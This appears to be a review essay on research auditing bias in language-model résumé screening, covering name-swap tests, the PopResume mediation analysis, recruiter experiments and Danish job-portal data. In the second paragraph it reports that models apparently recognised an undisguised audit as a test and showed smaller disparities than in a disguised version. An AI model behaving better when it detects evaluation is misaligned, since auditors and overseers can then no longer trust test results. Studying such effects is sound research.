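*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave language models pairs of résumés that differed only in the name, and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations. An employer that updates its software could therefore replace a bias against one group with a bias in its favour. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same design for gender and tests whether changing the model's instructions reduces the bias.

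The format of the test can also change the result. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that models deciding on charitable aid favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. The disparities were several times larger in a disguised version of the test, perhaps because the models had recognised the undisguised version as a test. An auditor should therefore present résumés the way the employer does.

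Random variation is another difficulty. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) scored 572 real CVs against job descriptions in 11 occupations. They added one line to the top of each CV, giving either a name or a statement of gender, ethnicity or origin. They also scored the unchanged CVs seven times to see how much the scores varied without any edits.

With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, adding a woman's name to CVs removed 39 per cent of the top-five candidates from the top five. Adding a man's name removed 35 per cent, and almost 30 per cent changed when the model scored the same CVs again, so the 39 per cent figure does not by itself show discrimination. Neither GPT-6 Luna nor GPT-6.1 Sol showed a significant demographic effect on scores, though such unstable scores could hide a small one. A more stable commercial model called JEV, which chooses between fixed answers instead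 of writing text, scored CVs with women's names 0.16 points higher than those with men's names on a 100-point scale.

These results suggest that the direct effects of gender are now small in at least some screening models, but they provide little evidence about mediated effects. Ul Haq and colleagues point out that real CVs can also reveal demographics through career gaps, which their test does not vary.

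### Changing the career as well as the name

*BiasLab* (2026) deals more directly with career breaks. It tested ten language models on the statement that candidates with an employment gap perform as well on the job as candidates without one, and on the reverse of that statement. All ten leaned towards agreeing with the original statement, GPT-5.2 most strongly. But a model that gives this answer might still give a lower score to a résumé with a gap, especially if the job advertisement asks for recent experience.

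*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) infers a model's preferences from its scores instead. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored invented freelancers for invented projects, using profiles that covered every combination of features so that each feature's weight could be estimated. Skills and experience counted heavily, and the model gave lower scores to freelancers who charged too little or too much. Here, "full-time" and "part-time" describe the project, not the freelancer's history, but an auditor could use the same design to vary career breaks or past hours.

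Suppose that such a test produced these scores for otherwise identical résumés:

| | No career break | Two-year break |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's name | 80 | 74 |
| Man's name | 80 | 70 |

A name swap would show no bias on résumés without a break and a bias of four points in women's favour on résumés with one. But if 40 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men in the applicant pool had taken a break, women would average 77.6 points and men 79, even though the program penalised women's breaks less. Kopp's study of Swiss recruiters found a similar pattern. To calculate these averages, the auditor needs to know how often women and men take breaks, which a name-swap test does not measure.

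### Résumés that resemble a population

*PopResume* is a dataset of 60,884 artificial résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. It tries to give women the careers that women in each occupation actually have, whereas a name-swap test puts a woman's name on a man's career.

The researchers took the gender, race, age, state and education of employed people aged 18 to 44 from a 2023 US population survey. They predicted each person's years of experience with a model trained on a long-running household survey, then added random variation. They drew first names from social security records by gender and age, and surnames from census figures by race. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé.

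Four language models read the résumés as text, and four vision-language models, which can also process images, read them as images with and without a photograph. Each model scored how well the candidate suited the job on a scale from 0 to 100. The models included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, all well behind the best models of late 2026, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

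The researchers estimated the natural direct and indirect effects of gender on the scores. They then split the indirect, or mediated, effect into what they call the business necessity path, which passes through education and years of experience, and the redlining path, which passes through names and addresses. For gender, the redlining effect comes almost entirely through names, because the only address is a state and men and women live in the same states.

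The size of each part can depend on which changes first. Suppose that a model's average scores are as follows when it treats everyone as a man:

| | Women's names and addresses | Men's names and addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Women's qualifications | 60 | 62 |
| Men's qualifications | 66 | 70 |

Changing qualifications first adds six points, and then changing names adds four. In the reverse order, names add two points and qualifications add eight. *PopResume* averages the two orders, attributing seven points of the ten-point difference to qualifications and three to names.

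The average hides the fact that the model scores the same qualifications differently depending on the name. Men's qualifications add eight points under men's names but only six under women's, and averaging assigns half of this two-point interaction to business necessity. An auditor who suspects unequal treatment should therefore publish the results for both orders along with the average.

### Five patterns

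The researchers examined 120 cases: five occupations, three résumé formats, two protected attributes (gender and race) and four models for each format. They counted an effect as significant if its 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero. The table gives the number of cases that fit each pattern, with an example for gender. One case can fit several patterns. In the examples, a positive number means an advantage for men.

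| Pattern | Cases | Example | Direct | Qualifications | Names and addresses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect without stated gender or race | 49 of 80 | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, accountants | +5.3 | +2.0 | −6.2 | +1.1 |
| Direct and mediated effects cancel | 6 of 120 | GPT-4o-mini, developers | −0.9 | +1.6 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Qualifications only | 6 of 120 | Llama-3.1-8B, teachers | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
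| Names and addresses only | 6 of 120 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, nurses, with photos | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Both mediated parts | 53 of 120 | Llama-3.1-8B, developers | −0.1 | +2.8 | −1.5 | +1.2 |

GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers best show why the split is useful. Men gained 1.6 points through their education and experience but lost almost the same amount through the other two routes, so the average scores of men and women differed by only 0.03 points. An auditor who compared only those averages might declare the model fair. If an employer then removed names to stop the model from favouring women, men could score higher than women on average.

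Adding a photo to the résumé noticeably increased the direct effect of gender in 8 of 20 comparisons. For construction labourers, the model InternVL2-8B favoured men by 0.1 points without a photo and by 7.4 points with one. However, the photos came from an image generator and could also have differed in hairstyle or glasses.

### Can a text résumé have a direct effect?

The second most common pattern, a direct effect in résumés that do not state gender or race, is also the hardest to explain. A language model can respond only to the text it is given. In these résumés, gender affects the text through the name, state, education and experience, all of which the graph treats as mediators. If the analysis recorded these mediators completely and exactly, it should therefore find no direct effect of gender.

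The researchers suggest that models infer gender from details such as names and education, and then use it. They may well be right, but an effect that passes through a name is a mediated effect on the graph.

A likelier explanation is that the analysis measures the mediators too coarsely. To keep the estimates stable, the researchers sorted first names into broad types such as "male-typical" and "neutral", and reduced seven levels of education to three. An associate's degree, which usually takes two years, falls into the same group as a bachelor's degree. If more of the men than the women in that group had a bachelor's degree, and the model gave higher scores for it, the calculation could count the effect of the degree as a direct effect of gender.

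Names cause a further problem. Separating the effect of gender from the effect of a name requires comparing men and women with the same type of name, and very few men have names typical of women. The errors in the two estimates can then be large and opposite. For the accountants, Gemini's direct effect of +5.3 and its effect of −6.2 through names and addresses may partly be such errors, and their sum of about −1 is probably more reliable than either. The 49 cases out of 80 are therefore weak evidence of direct discrimination. A good check, which the researchers propose for future work, would be to build a bias of known size into a model along a chosen path and see whether the method finds it.

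### Years of experience as business necessity

The label on the qualifications path is open to a different objection. Years of experience depend partly on who looks after children:

- gender → care duties → career breaks → years of experience → score

The dataset reproduces the result of this path because the model that predicted experience used gender as an input. If a woman has five years less experience than a man of the same age and education because she was at home with children, every point she loses for it counts as business necessity. In court, an employer might have to prove that those years matter for the job. Labeling experience a business necessity takes this for granted in all five occupations, and for the fifteenth year of experience as much as for the second.

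The résumés also put career breaks in the wrong place. The published rules start the first job at the end of education and place later jobs one after another until the years of experience run out. A 40-year-old who graduated at 22 and has 13 years of experience would appear to have stopped working at 35, although the survey covered only employed people. If a model lowers her score for five years of apparent unemployment, the analysis counts that penalty as business necessity too.

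The résumés don't include weekly hours, so *PopResume* cannot test how a screener treats part-time work. It also gives a single figure for education and experience combined, so an employer who wants to defend a degree requirement, but not a penalty for years spent caring for children, cannot tell how much of GPT-4o-mini's 1.6 points comes from each.

The researchers acknowledge that other classifications are possible and that fairness depends on the context. They have published the data and code, so others could treat experience as a third type of mediator. The analysis would then average six orders instead of two and need more data for equally precise estimates. Separating career breaks from other reasons for having less experience would require new résumés that show when and why people stopped working.

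### From the ranking to the shortlist

A fairer score helps candidates only if it changes whom recruiters select. Fabris and colleagues tested this with their 142 online participants, using European and non-European candidates they had designed to be equally suitable. One version of each list ranked candidates by how suitable independent raters had found them. In a second version, each place had an 80 per cent chance of going to a European, and in a third, a 20 per cent chance.

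| Order of the list | Non-Europeans' chance of selection, compared with Europeans' |
|---|---|
| By suitability | 12% lower |
| Europeans favoured | 22% lower |
| Non-Europeans favoured | 1% lower |

The order clearly mattered. Moving Europeans up gave them a large advantage, whereas moving non-Europeans up by the same method only brought them level. In the tasks where participants relied most on the order, the disadvantage for non-Europeans ranged from 41 per cent to 2 per cent. In the tasks where they relied on it least, the disadvantage was at most 4 per cent in the two manipulated lists.

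The participants' choices also show the limits of a name swap. They selected 17 per cent of Europeans and 18 per cent of long-settled non-Europeans, whose profiles differed from Europeans' only in the name, so an audit based on names would have found almost no difference. But they selected only 12 per cent of recent migrants, who had foreign employers and universities and described their experience in less usual words. The disadvantage came through the career history, and correcting the order of the list does not change how a recruiter reads that history.

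Twelve people with recruitment experience also took part in interviews. Most assumed the software had sorted candidates by years of experience or number of matching skills, although it used a broader rating. Fabris and colleagues warn that a recruiter who believes this may stop reading too early. Someone with fewer years of experience because of part-time work could lose out as a result, even if the software ignored working hours. The experiment did not test this, because it did not vary work gaps between the groups and left out contract type.

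### Recruiters and software at a Danish job site

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied real recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The company's recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for suitable candidates and contact them about vacancies. Since 2023, software has first shown the recruiters 100 recommended candidates, whom they may consider or ignore. The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each group of candidates, Kaya and Bogers divide the share of all available women who were in the group by the share of all available men who were, so 1 means equal rates.

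| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who ignored the software | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who considered its list | 0.85 |
| – from the software's list | 0.79 |
| – from their own search afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters contacted men and women at more similar rates than the software recommended them, and the rates were most similar when recruiters looked at the recommendations and then searched for themselves. Kaya and Bogers conclude that combining the two works better than using either alone. The evidence for this is weaker than for the difference between recruiters and software, because recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the vacancy's difficulty or industry. The vacancies where they used the recommendations may have differed from the others from the start.

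The ratios also mix all occupations together, which raises the same problem as the Berkeley admissions figures. If employers advertised more jobs in construction than in nursing, recruiters would contact fewer women even if they treated everybody alike. But occupation does not seem to explain everything. Recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men in about 85 per cent of the 87 job categories, including nursing, where the ratio was 0.87. In executive management, however, it was 1.39.

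Jobindex has hidden candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters since 2021, so the remaining gap must come mainly through other information. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned old biases from the time when recruiters could still see names and photographs. Working hours may also contribute, because recruiters can filter CVs by full-time or part-time work. If Danish women and men wanted full-time jobs as often as Kopp's Swiss jobseekers (65 and 92 per cent), a full-time filter alone would produce a ratio of 0.71, close to the 0.69 for the candidates recruiters saw when they ignored the software. Danish jobseekers may want different hours from Swiss ones, and recruiters do not always use the filter. But Jobindex records recruiters' searches, so it could compare women's share of the results with and without the filter.
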